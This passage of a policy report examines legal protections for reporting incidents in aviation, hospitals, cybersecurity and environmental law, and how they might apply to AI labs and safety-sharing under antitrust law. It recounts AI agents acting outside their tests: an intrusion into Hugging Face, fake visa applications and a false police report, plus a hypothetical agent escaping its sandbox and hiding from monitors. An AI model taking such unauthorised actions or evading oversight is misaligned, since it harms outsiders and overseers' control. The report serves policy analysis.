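| 2025 | About 11,000 |
| February 2026 | 8,846 |

The waiver cannot explain most of this growth, because its main terms have changed little since 1979. Filing online is easier than mailing a form, and many airlines now run their own reporting programs and forward reports to NASA. FAA's *Aviation Voluntary Reporting Programs* counts 767 such programs at 262 operators. The number of flights also affects the number of reports, as the drop during the pandemic in 2020 shows.

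*The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) describes an earlier FAA program that collected reports of near collisions from 1968 to 1971. The program at first offered reporters immunity from punishment. The FAA withdrew the immunity after about a year, and reports fell so sharply that it abandoned the program. This is good evidence that people who distrust a regulator will not report their mistakes to it without protection.

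The second change came in 1976, when NASA replaced the FAA as the recipient of reports and the number of reports rose about tenfold. The FAA's own program had already offered to waive penalties, so the offer of protection cannot explain the increase on its own. Trust in NASA is the most likely reason, but other things changed at the same time. Pilots' and controllers' organizations, which had opposed the FAA's program, agreed to recommend the new one after the FAA made concessions, such as leaving airlines' names out of the database.

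In 1979 the FAA's head, Langhorne Bond, tried to abolish the waiver. At that time a single report protected everyone involved in an incident. Bond told Congress that the FAA had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, and that immunity had blocked another 116. At least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to breaking a rule.

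The program's defenders thought Bond exaggerated the damage. The program's managers examined about 3,300 FAA inquiries from 1978 and found a matching report for only 175. Congressman John Burton, who led the subcommittee that oversaw the FAA, calculated that 28% of the blocked cases had failed because the FAA did not check with NASA within the 45 days allowed. The two sides compromised, and the waiver now protects only the person who files the report, and only if that person has no recent violation.

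The narrower waiver does not seem to have reduced the number of reports. NASA received about 16,000 in the three years before Bond's proposal. *Application of the Epidemiological Model in Studying Human Error in Aviation*, by Cheaney and Billings, gives a total of more than 25,000 a little over four years into the program, so reports were arriving at least as fast as before. But fewer incidents could have been reported without the count showing it. Eisenbraun pointed out that a captain and a copilot now each had to file to protect themselves, so one incident might produce two reports.

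Trust in NASA best explains why the system succeeded where the FAA's had failed, and the waiver gives individual pilots a reason to file reports. AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, says pilots often file to get the waiver. *Nuclear-Power-Safety Reporting System* (Finlayson and Ims, 1983), a study of the program done for the US nuclear regulator, found that participants credited both features with much of the program's success, and recommended that nuclear power copy them.

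Reporters can also see results. One pilot flying to Las Vegas on a moonless night received clearance to descend to 3,500 feet. He had to ask at least three times before a controller told him that the minimum safe altitude was 4,800 feet. His report was the second of its kind, so NASA alerted the FAA, which changed the procedure. In its first quarter, the reporting system sent 130 alerts and received replies to 108, according to *NASA aviation safety reporting system*. It has now sent more than 8,150. NASA acknowledges that nobody can count the accidents these alerts prevented.

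An AI exchange could copy aviation's use of a neutral recipient more easily than its waiver of penalties. Most people who report to NASA are individuals protecting their own licenses, and AI engineers have no license to lose. An engineer who reports a near miss at her lab is more likely to fear her employer, and a regulator's promise not to penalize her would not help with that. The lab may fear a lawsuit, which the aviation waiver does not address.

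### Hospitals: a privilege for safety analysis

A hospital that investigates a medical error risks producing evidence for the patient's lawsuit. Many states protected doctors' reviews of each other's work, but the rules varied, and a hospital could lose the protection by showing a review to outsiders. This made it difficult for hospitals to learn from each other's mistakes. The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 created a national legal privilege for information that hospitals and other health care providers report to a patient safety organization. The Department of Health and Human Services keeps a list of these organizations, which collect reports from many providers and look for patterns.

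The act protects "patient safety work product," which includes reports and analyses that a provider prepares for and sends to a patient safety organization, the organization's own analyses, and the provider's internal deliberations about what to report. With narrow exceptions, nobody can obtain this material through discovery or a public-records request, or use it as evidence in a lawsuit or disciplinary hearing. For example, a court can admit it in a criminal case if it contains evidence of a crime and the information is not reasonably available elsewhere.

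The privilege does not cover medical records, bills or any other original record, even if the hospital sends a copy to the patient safety organization. Suppose a nurse gives a patient ten times the correct dose of a drug. The patient can obtain the chart that records the dose and question the nurse under oath. But the patient cannot obtain the analysis the hospital prepared for the organization, which may include the fact that two vials looked alike and that a pharmacist had complained about them. The patient can still find out about the complaint by asking the right question.

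The hardest disputes involve documents that serve two purposes. States often require hospitals to record serious incidents, and a hospital may want to use the same report for its patient safety organization. HHS advised in 2016 that a record made to meet an outside legal requirement is not privileged. In 2017 Florida's supreme court ruled that a patient's family could obtain incident reports that state law required the hospital to keep. But in 2024 the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected a test that would have protected only documents made solely for a patient safety organization. Hospitals therefore cannot always know, when staff write a report, whether it will stay confidential.

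The HHS inspector general's report *Patient Safety Organizations* (2019) found that about 59% of general hospitals worked with one of these organizations more than ten years after the act passed. Nearly all of those hospitals found the organization valuable, and 80% said its feedback and analysis had helped prevent future harm. Hospitals that did not join often thought participating would duplicate their existing work. The inspector general also found that uncertainty about the legal protection had slowed the program, as had the effort of converting records into a standard format. The national database meant to combine the organizations' reports did not begin publishing results until 2019.

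These answers suggest that useful feedback best explains why hospitals stay, while the privilege makes them willing to put their analysis in writing. The evidence is only moderately strong, because hospitals judged the program's value themselves and those that found it worthless had probably left. Insurance rules also encouraged participation. Since 2017, hospitals with more than 50 beds have had to work with a patient safety organization, or adopt an approved alternative, if they want contracts with health plans sold on the Affordable Care Act's insurance exchanges.

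Participation does not show that hospitals report most of their errors. The inspector general found that hospitals' incident reporting systems captured only about 14% of the harm Medicare patients suffered in October 2008, mainly because staff did not recognize most of the events as reportable. The act's rules took effect in January 2009, so the privilege was not yet fully in place. A later review of patients from October 2018 found that hospitals still failed to capture about half of the harm. Hospitals' software, training and payment rules also changed over that decade, so the privilege may have had little to do with the improvement.

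A privilege against lawsuits also doesn't address staff's fear of their superiors. *Barriers to Incident Reporting by Physicians*, a survey of surgeons, found that 60% of trainees did not think staff felt comfortable speaking up when someone in authority did something unsafe, and only 20% thought those in authority were open to staff's concerns about safety. The 2005 act forbids hospitals from punishing employees for good-faith reports, but that may not reassure a junior surgeon who expects a bad reference for reporting.

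More reports may not make patients safer either, because a hospital has to investigate them and change its practices before patients benefit. British reviews have consistently found little evidence that hospital reporting systems improved safety, according to *Duties of Candour in Healthcare*, which examines proposals for confidential investigations there. In the United States, researchers found preventable harm in 7% of admissions to 11 Massachusetts hospitals, according to *The Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop*, which tests a way of giving staff better feedback on their reports.

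### Cybersecurity: what the 2015 act protects

A company under attack can help others by passing on technical details, such as the internet address the intruder used. Before 2015, company lawyers worried that this might break privacy or wiretapping laws. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies share two kinds of information "notwithstanding any other provision of law":

- **Cyber threat indicators** describe an attack or a way of carrying one out. Examples include malicious code, a security vulnerability and a method of getting past a security control.
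- **Defensive measures** detect, prevent or reduce a threat. A rule that blocks a known malicious program is one example, but the act excludes measures that damage other people's systems.

Before sharing an indicator, a company must remove any personal information it knows the indicator contains, unless that information is directly related to the threat. It can do this by hand or with software. If the company follows the act, courts must dismiss lawsuits over sharing the indicator or monitoring its own systems for security purposes. Companies that send information electronically to the federal government generally must use a channel run by DHS to get this protection.

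Government agencies cannot release the shared information under public-records laws, and sharing it with the government does not waive a company's trade-secret protection or legal privileges, as Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025) explains. CISA 2015 also exempts such sharing between companies from antitrust law. Regulators cannot use the information to take enforcement action against a company's lawful activities, but they can use it when writing cybersecurity rules. The government can also use it for some purposes besides cybersecurity, including preventing a specific threat of death and prosecuting identity theft.

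The act doesn't remove a company's liability for the breach itself. If thieves steal guests' passport numbers from a hotel chain, the act protects the chain when it sends other hotels the thieves' internet address, but the guests can still sue it for poor security. The act also mainly covers information about what the attacker did. It offers much less protection to a company that wants to explain why its staff ignored a warning. Lawyers told Schwarcz and colleagues that they tried to keep this kind of report from being written down.

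### Did companies use the government's feed?

In 2016 DHS opened Automated Indicator Sharing, a free service that passes threat indicators between computers within minutes. Nextgov, a government technology news site, reported in 2018 that about 190 organizations outside the federal government received the feed but only six contributed to it. Some of the six may have passed on information from many members, so the number of original sources was probably higher.

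The department's inspector general reported in 2020 that participation had grown but that many indicators lacked the context users needed to act on them. A 2024 report found that the number of indicators shared through the service fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022. A major federal participant had stopped contributing because of security concerns, and the agency that ran the service had no strategy for recruiting and keeping contributors. The volume later recovered, but a few participants supplied most of it.

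The same liability protection applied throughout the rise, the 93% fall and the recovery, so it cannot explain any of them. The quality of the feed and the decisions of a few large contributors are better explanations. The figures do not show that protection is useless, because they largely omit what companies share through private industry groups. Wiley Rein, a law firm that advises companies on security, says in *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) that organizations increased their sharing over the decade, often relying on the act. It credits the act with helping companies and the FBI respond to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group that broke into American telephone networks. But organizations might have shared more anyway as attacks grew worse.

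### The lapses of 2025 and 2026

Congress wrote the act to last ten years, and it expired on September 30, 2025, just before the federal government shut down. On November 12 Congress revived it until January 30, 2026. It then lapsed again until February 3, when President Trump signed an extension to September 30, 2026 that applied retroactively to the original expiration date. Congress later extended it to December 11, 2026.

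The first lapse lasted six weeks, long enough that an immediate collapse in sharing would have been visible. Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* reported that the effect on actual data sharing seemed limited. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share information about attacks, said in October 2026 that he had not seen "too much change" without a long-term extension. But he told Roll Call (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026) that the uncertainty might have discouraged some organizations from starting to share and others from sharing more.

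Neither account is based on published counts, and the lapses are a weak test of what permanent repeal would do. Companies had good reason to expect a renewal, and one Senate bill would have protected anything they shared in the meantime. They had also spent ten years building the software and personal contacts that sharing depends on, which would not disappear in six weeks. The experience suggests that established members of a group share mainly because they trust each other and get useful information back. Protection may matter more to companies deciding whether to join, but those that stay out are hard to count.

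Industry groups consider the protection essential. On November 1, 2026, thirty-five business associations wrote to congressional leaders, asking them to keep a ten-year renewal of the act in the annual defense bill. Section 1706 of the House version would extend the act through 2035 and add a definition of AI, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) reported that industry groups also warned in July that a lapse would endanger Gold Eagle, the Treasury Department's new clearinghouse for vulnerabilities.

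Riley reports in *National security depends on reauthorized cyber-threat sharing law* that the House passed the defense bill 216 to 212 on July 22. A Senate vote to begin debate on the bill had failed eight days earlier. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible for the act, has separately blocked a long-term renewal. He wants it to bar the government from pressuring social media companies to restrict speech.

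In early December, negotiators were still working on a final defense bill, and the act was days from expiring. Defense Daily's *Courtney Sees CR Extending Into March With Defense Increase Over FY ‘26* reported that Congressman Joe Courtney expected Congress to extend temporary government funding into March. Recent extensions of the act have been included in government funding bills, so another short extension is plausible, but companies would face the same uncertainty in the spring.

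Daniel would like a medium-length renewal to give Congress time to update the act for AI. He thinks its existing definitions arguably cover much of what AI companies need to share, but he would add terms for newer threats such as distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model's abilities by collecting many of its answers.

### Environmental violations: a comparison between states

Aviation, hospital and cybersecurity protections applied nationwide, so there is no unprotected group for comparison. American environmental law comes closer to a controlled test. From 1993 onward, more than 20 states passed laws to encourage companies to inspect their own facilities and report violations. Some states made the inspection documents privileged, some gave companies immunity from state penalties if they promptly disclosed and corrected the violations they found, and some did both. Companies in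 the remaining states had neither protection.

The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has had its own self-reporting policy since 1995. A company that finds a violation through routine checks, reports it within 21 days and corrects it can avoid the part of the fine that reflects how serious the offense was. It may still have to pay back any money it saved by breaking the rules. Violations that caused serious harm do not qualify. Because the policy is federal, researchers can compare how often companies in different states report under it.

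*Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) found that facilities were more likely to report their own violations if they had immunity for what they disclosed, and also if they had recently faced inspections or other enforcement. A company has more reason to report a violation when it thinks the regulator may discover it anyway.

This is better evidence that immunity increases reporting than any from hospitals or cybersecurity. But states chose whether to pass these laws, so other differences between the states may explain part of the result, as in the study of volunteers. A 1998 survey by the National Conference of State Legislatures found that the state laws made no clear difference to whether facilities inspected themselves or disclosed violations.

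The companies' reports also tended to concern minor problems. Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico's *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004) compared self-reported violations with those the EPA found itself. Companies mostly reported paperwork failures, such as not filing a required form, so a count of disclosures would overstate what the EPA learned. An AI exchange that measured its success by the number of reports could make the same mistake if labs sent it hundreds of trivial anomalies but didn't report a model's escape.

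*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) later found that facilities which reported violations then improved their compliance and environmental performance. Regulators also inspected them less often afterward, which gave companies another reason to report. The improvement may partly reflect which companies volunteer, since managers already trying to fix problems are more likely to look for violations and disclose them.

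## What protects an AI firm that reports an incident or a vulnerability today?

No federal statute written for AI protects American developers that report incidents or vulnerabilities. They have no equivalent of the waiver that pilots get from the FAA or the privilege that covers hospitals' safety analysis. CNA explained in September 2026 that federal law also generally doesn't require AI developers to disclose deceptive conduct, alarming new capabilities or other dangerous behavior that has not yet caused concrete harm. A lab that discovers such behavior in testing can therefore often legally say nothing.

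Laws that apply to companies in general cover some incidents. A publicly traded company must tell investors about a cyber incident within four business days of concluding that it is material to them. All 50 states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain kinds of their personal data. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can pursue a developer that hides known dangers or makes false claims about its safeguards. The Justice Department could try to prosecute a developer that knowingly or recklessly let its system commit a crime. A June 2026 executive order directed the department to prioritize computer crimes committed with AI, including the misuse of AI agents, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*.

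Under the Justice Department's general policy, a company that promptly discloses its own crime, cooperates and repairs the harm can often avoid prosecution. This helps only with criminal liability, and a lab that doubts whether its AI agent's intrusion was a crime may not want to describe it to prosecutors.

In early August, weeks after an unreleased model caused the Hugging Face intrusion, the White House showed AI companies the final version of its framework for overseeing advanced models. According to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026), the framework had no process for companies to report publicly on real-world incidents that a model causes before its release.

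### State and European reporting laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and applies to developers that train models with very large amounts of computing power. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

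Few incidents meet the definition. It covers injuries or deaths that result from the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or from a loss of control over the model. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of an event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. The only category that requires no actual harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, and this counts only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

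California's public-records law does not apply to these reports, so a journalist or a rival cannot use it to obtain them. The Office of Emergency Services can still pass them to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies, after considering the risk to trade secrets and security. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. SB 53 does not reduce that penalty for a firm that reports promptly, or protect the firm from lawsuits. A court could also order the firm to hand over its copy of the report, because the public-records exemption does not make the report privileged.

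The act does protect employees responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents. A lab cannot retaliate against them if they reasonably believe that its activities pose a serious catastrophic danger and report this to the authorities or to a manager with power to investigate. This addresses the engineer's fear of her employer, which aviation's waiver does not cover.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It resembles California's law but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident after determining that one has occurred. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act does not let private individuals sue over a missed report, but it does not stop them from suing over the incident itself. Because the deadline is short, a lab will often have to write its first account before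 it understands the cause, and a mistaken guess in that account could later look like an admission or a cover-up.

The European Union's AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Several leading labs have signed a voluntary code of practice that gives them two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The duty may not cover a model that the provider has never put on the market, as with the July intrusion.

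Officials who receive a report must keep trade secrets and other sensitive information confidential. It is less certain that a firm will get leniency for reporting. When national authorities fine a company for breaking most other parts of the act, they must consider whether it reported the violation itself. The rules for fining providers of general-purpose models do not list self-reporting as a factor, although the Commission must take account of commitments made under the code. Fines for these providers can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

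A firm may have to disclose evidence in court even if the AI Office keeps its report confidential. Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products marketed after December 9, 2026, software counts as a product. A judge can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence once an injured person has presented a plausible claim.

### The October warning

In late September 2026 Anthropic found that its models had been acting outside their tests, and told the authorities. One test model had used a public form on the State Department's website to apply for 20 nonimmigrant visas, one in May and 19 in August. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* says that the department did not process any of the applications and that nobody had broken into its systems. RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo* describes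 another incident, in which Philadelphia's police received a false homicide report.

The response came from the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials that President Trump had set up days earlier to recommend how the government should oversee AI. (The administration now calls AI "super intelligence.") The group said that notifying those affected and repairing the damage were national security duties, not optional. It demanded full transparency from Anthropic and expected companies to make amends to anyone harmed. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and leader of the group, said of AI products that hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible," MeriTalk reported.

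The warning did not specify a penalty or a way of enforcing the duty. It drew on the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page set of commitments that six companies signed on September 29. Those commitments are voluntary, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The Super Intelligence Force held its first official meeting on October 15 and did not discuss new laws or rules, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). It commissioned the president's science advisers to study AI risks, including how to keep models under control and who is accountable for them, according to Gold's *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (2026). The group's recommendations are due in February 2027. Clayton said that mandatory reporting was under consideration, and Emil Michael, a senior defense official,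 is designing a system for labs to warn the government of breaches and other problems.

The warning had mixed effects on a lab's incentive to report. It made the likely consequences worse for a lab that hides an incident the government later discovers. But Anthropic received a public rebuke after coming forward, so a lab that thought nobody else would ever notice its model's mistake might conclude that silence was safer.

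On October 16, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published ten voluntary practices they had written for companies that train or test AI agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes the practices in detail. Under the practices, a "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise the operator's limits or oversight. An agent that follows a hacker's hidden instructions does not count, because the hacker instructed it. A near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident.

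Under the practices, companies should first make any report the law requires, then volunteer further information about incidents and near misses to specialist centers at NIST and the NSA. They should also preserve the model's weights, its reasoning and its rejected actions, so that investigators can reconstruct what happened. Many breach lawyers advise the opposite, according to interviews by Schwarcz and colleagues. The practices do not mention legal privilege, and National Law Review recommends that a lawyer direct the investigation where appropriate. It also expects courts to treat the practices as a benchmark for reasonable care. If so, following them will strengthen a lab's defense against a negligence claim and ignoring them will weaken it, even though they are voluntary.

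The definition of a control incident is broad enough to cover the visa applications, because it includes unauthorized communication with outsiders. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that exchange technical details of threats to computer systems. It probably does not cover the visa applications, because the model filled in a form that anyone could use and did not defeat any security control. The government is therefore asking for some reports that its main law on information sharing may not protect.

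### The November advice

Less than a month after the warning, Super Intelligence Force officials recommended an incentive at a White House meeting on November 12: agencies would limit legal liability for cyber incidents for the next 12 months, and possibly longer. An unnamed administration official described the recommendation to Bloomberg, as relayed in Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*. The official said that agencies' standards for deciding when to act over a cyber incident might be out of date and might discourage companies from sharing important information.

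Reports of the meeting differ on whom the advice would help. Bloomberg reported that the aim was to encourage AI companies to report serious incidents. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* describes relief for companies when AI-driven attacks overwhelm their defenses. The official statement, quoted in CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, concerned critical infrastructure providers, such as banks and energy companies, and addressed reporting standards for AI developers separately.

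Hugging Face would qualify under Bloomberg's version and Geller's, since it is an AI company and was the victim of an attack. OpenAI, whose agents carried out the attack, would benefit only if the relief also covers companies that cause incidents. Geller's version, the official statement and the administration's earlier remarks all suggest that it does not. In September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress not to give AI labs "a blank check on liability," according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*. Leniency for a hacked bank would be consistent with that position and with Clayton's statement that developers are responsible for what their products do, but leniency for the lab whose agent hacked the bank would be hard to reconcile with either.

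The press reports do not identify the agencies the officials meant or show that any agency changed its policy. Infobae's *El grupo de asesores de IA de Trump busca que bancos* (2026) notes that the official statement left open whether reporting would be voluntary and whether the new protection would replace the 2015 act or add to it. The administration had not announced any mandatory reporting rule by mid-November, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'*.

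Even if every federal agency followed the advice, it would protect companies only from those agencies. An agency can usually choose which cases to bring, but it cannot waive other people's claims. A customer whose data was stolen could still sue for negligence, and shareholders could sue over a misleading statement to investors. State attorneys general enforce their own laws and do not answer to the White House, as Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI shows.

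The protection might not last even against the agencies. Federal agencies generally have five years to seek a civil penalty. A company that reported an incident in December 2026 could face a penalty in 2029, after the 12 months ended and perhaps under a new administration, unless the agency had made a promise that a court would enforce. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, belongs to the Super Intelligence Force and attended the November meeting. Yet the FTC had laid the groundwork for legal action against AI companies over product safety weeks before that meeting, and days after the companies signed the Accord.

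A lawyer has almost nothing to rely on when an agency gives unpublished advice at a closed meeting. The agency could make the offer more useful by publishing a policy with conditions, as the Environmental Protection Agency did for companies that report their own violations. The lawyer could then tell a client exactly what to report, by when, and which penalties the agency would reduce.

### Gold Eagle and the Shared AI Findings Exchange

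Advanced AI models can find security flaws in widely used software faster than people can fix them. In July 2026 the White House announced that it would bring together AI developers and companies that run essential services to share these flaws and coordinate repairs (Carrier Management, 2026). The resulting clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, operates under Executive Order 14409 (*AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, 2026). The Treasury Department and DHS's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency oversee it. Gold Eagle coordinates the search for flaws, checks that they are real and helps distribute the repairs. It began with the financial sector, and Bessent says the Treasury has tried to share what it learns there with other industries.

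Suppose a lab's model finds a flaw in payment software that 300 banks use. The software's maker may worry that customers will sue. A bank that has already noticed suspicious activity may worry about its regulators, and its contract with the maker may forbid it to discuss the software with outsiders. The lab may have learned of the flaw while working for a client that wants secrecy.

The executive order cannot remove these risks, because a president cannot bar private lawsuits or cancel state law by setting up a clearinghouse. Gold Eagle's participants rely instead on the 2015 act, which treats a security vulnerability as a threat indicator that companies can share. In September, Faegre Drinker (2026) warned that the act's expiration could materially change the risk of disclosing a vulnerability. Congress has since extended the act, but only to December 11.

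The act leaves some gaps. A banker who emails the details to a contact at the Treasury instead of using the DHS channel may not be protected. The act also does not shield a company from liability for how it discovered a flaw. If the lab's model found it by probing a bank's live system without permission, the bank could still sue over the probing. A bank that receives a warning and does nothing also takes a risk, because the warning is evidence of what it knew. The act states that it creates no duty to respond to a warning, but a customer could argue that ordinary negligence law does.

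AI developers may prefer to share incidents with each other without involving government. This is the idea behind the Shared AI Findings Exchange, the confidential incident pool that the Linux Foundation opened for comment in August 2026. A private exchange can make its members promise to keep reports secret, to submit them by a deadline and not to use them against each other. Those promises would be a contract among the members, so they could not bind an injured outsider, a state attorney general or a judge who orders the exchange to hand over a report.

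Members of such an exchange would therefore also depend on the 2015 act for much of their protection. The act could protect a description of how an agent escaped and which flaw it used, but probably not an explanation of why the lab's staff failed to notice. If the exchange wants both, it could ask for them in separate documents, so that a dispute over the explanation does not threaten the protection of the description.

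### One incident under all the rules

An earlier example shows how these rules combine. An agent escaped its test environment and entered a logistics company's server after engineers had ignored two alerts. Suppose the lab is a large Californian developer, the model is unreleased, nobody is injured, and the lab discovers the intrusion on December 7, 2026.

| Who might receive a report | Does the lab have to report? | What protects the lab | What remains exposed |
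|---|---|---|---|
| The logistics company | Usually not, though the federal practices recommend it | Very little | The company learns whom to sue |
| Investors | Only if the lab's shares are publicly traded and the incident is material | Nothing, since the filing is public | Shareholders can sue if the filing misleads them |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Only if the agent's deception of the lab revealed a greater catastrophic risk | Exemption from public-records requests | Other agencies may see the report, and a court may order its disclosure |
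| The EU's AI Office | Probably not, because the model is unreleased | Officials' duty of confidentiality | Fines and lawsuits, if European law applies |
| The centers at NIST and the NSA | No | Public-records exemptions for trade secrets, and possibly the 2015 act | The practices promise no leniency |
| Gold Eagle | No | The 2015 act, for the security flaw | The ignored alerts |
| A private exchange | No | The members' contract, and the 2015 act for technical details | The ignored alerts, if a court orders disclosure |
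| The Justice Department | No | A chance of avoiding prosecution | Every civil claim |

The logistics company needs the information most, because its server is still vulnerable. The federal practices advise the lab to send the company's security staff a timeline and transcripts of what the agent did. Those documents would help the company repair its server and also prove its $40 million claim.

Ordinary evidence rules give the lab some protection in that case. A plaintiff in federal court generally cannot use repairs made after an accident to prove negligence, so fixing the alert system would not count against the lab. Most federal courts do not extend this rule to the investigation that led to the repair. If the lab offers to compensate the logistics company, the company generally cannot use the offer or anything the two sides say while negotiating to prove that the lab was at fault. It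 can still prove the same facts from the lab's logs.

A cautious lawyer would probably have the lab prepare a short technical description for the exchange and Gold Eagle, and discuss the ignored alerts only in a separate analysis for the lawyer. Other labs would then learn how the agent got out but not why two warnings failed to stop it, even though their own alert systems may well have the same weakness.

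If the lab shares the technical description by December 11, the 2015 act will continue to protect that disclosure even if the act then expires. The act would cover a disclosure on December 14 only if Congress had renewed it by then or later renewed it retroactively.

If agencies follow Geller's version of the November advice, they could excuse the logistics company for the weakness in its server because an AI agent overwhelmed its defenses, but still penalize the lab that told them about the attack.

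Voluntary reports would become compulsory if a few facts were different. If the agent ran on a model already on sale in Europe and the intrusion was a serious cybersecurity breach, a lab that had signed the EU code would have to report by December 12. If the agent had also hidden its activity from the lab's monitors in a way that showed a greater catastrophic risk, the lab would have to report to California by December 22. If the lab had discovered and confirmed the same deception on January 4, 2027, New York's deadline would be January 7.

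## Can rival AI developers pool safety findings without breaking antitrust law?

Rival AI developers can probably already share most technical safety findings lawfully. Agreeing to delay a release is much legally riskier, even for safety reasons. A bill introduced in Congress in July 2026 would exempt both from antitrust law when they address certain serious dangers.

### Why agreements between rivals are risky

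The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A company that slows development on its own has made no such agreement. OpenAI paused part of its training after the Hugging Face intrusion, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, and needed no exemption. If OpenAI and Google had agreed to pause together, a customer could have sued them for depriving it of better or cheaper models.

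Courts treat agreements to fix prices, rig bids, divide up a market or restrict output as illegal **per se**, which means the companies cannot defend them by showing that they did no harm or served a good cause. Courts judge most other agreements by their effects, under the **rule of reason**. The plaintiff must show harm to competition, and the companies can respond that the agreement made competition work better. These cases are slow and expensive, and plaintiffs often lose them.

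Courts usually apply the rule of reason to exchanges of information. The antitrust risk is greatest when the information, such as a launch date, helps rivals predict each other's prices, costs or plans.

An agreement to delay a launch looks more like a restriction on output. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court would probably reject safety as a justification if it saw the agreement that way. In a 1978 case, a society of engineers had banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defense because it amounted to a claim that competition itself was harmful. AI labs would be making a similar claim if they defended a joint delay by saying that racing each other was unsafe. They would have a better chance if the delay were a necessary part of a wider project, such as joint testing.

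### Does antitrust law stop labs from sharing?

The main example is distillation, training one model on the outputs of another to copy its abilities. Developers often distill their own models, but some Chinese labs have allegedly distilled American models in secret. *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, a summary of the July bill from Senator Adam Schiff's office, says that Anthropic caught Chinese labs using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. A lab that spreads its queries across several American companies is harder to spot, because each company sees only some of them. The companies could compare account details, network addresses and patterns of use.

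Chris Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum, told a House subcommittee in June that antitrust law was hindering cooperation between AI developers. He said the Forum's members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation and "have not had a conversation about how to counter it." Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* quotes these remarks. In *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), he asked for clear guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law, especially about distillation.

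Meserole is well placed to know, but the Forum's members would also benefit from an exemption. However, the Forum has a policy against lobbying, and he did not endorse a bill. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) had reported two months earlier that the three companies were already sharing information through the Forum to detect distillation. Antitrust worries therefore seem to have limited this cooperation without preventing it.

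Much of the other evidence also comes from people who want to change the law. The Just Security article says that employees of leading labs often cite their lawyers' antitrust concerns in off-the-record discussions. Its authors developed an earlier version of the proposal and advised the bill's sponsors. They acknowledge that competitive pressure and personal rivalries may also keep the companies from cooperating, and an exemption would not remove either obstacle.

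The labs' own behavior gives some reason to doubt that they badly need antitrust guidance. In September 2026, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks and did not need an antitrust waiver, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. Two days later, Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that any leading lab with a concern could have a meeting and that none had asked for one, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. One might expect companies that badly needed an answer to ask, but their lawyers may have preferred not to describe their plans to a prosecutor, or may have thought that only Congress could protect them enough.

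It is also uncertain how much safer the public would be if the labs shared more about distillation. Meserole testified that distillation had helped cut the American lead over foreign models from 12–18 months to 4–6 months. But *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) argues that policymakers should first ask how much distillation adds to the threat. Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher who testified to a Senate committee, supports sharing threat intelligence partly because it also helps against other kinds of misuse.

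### What protection exists now

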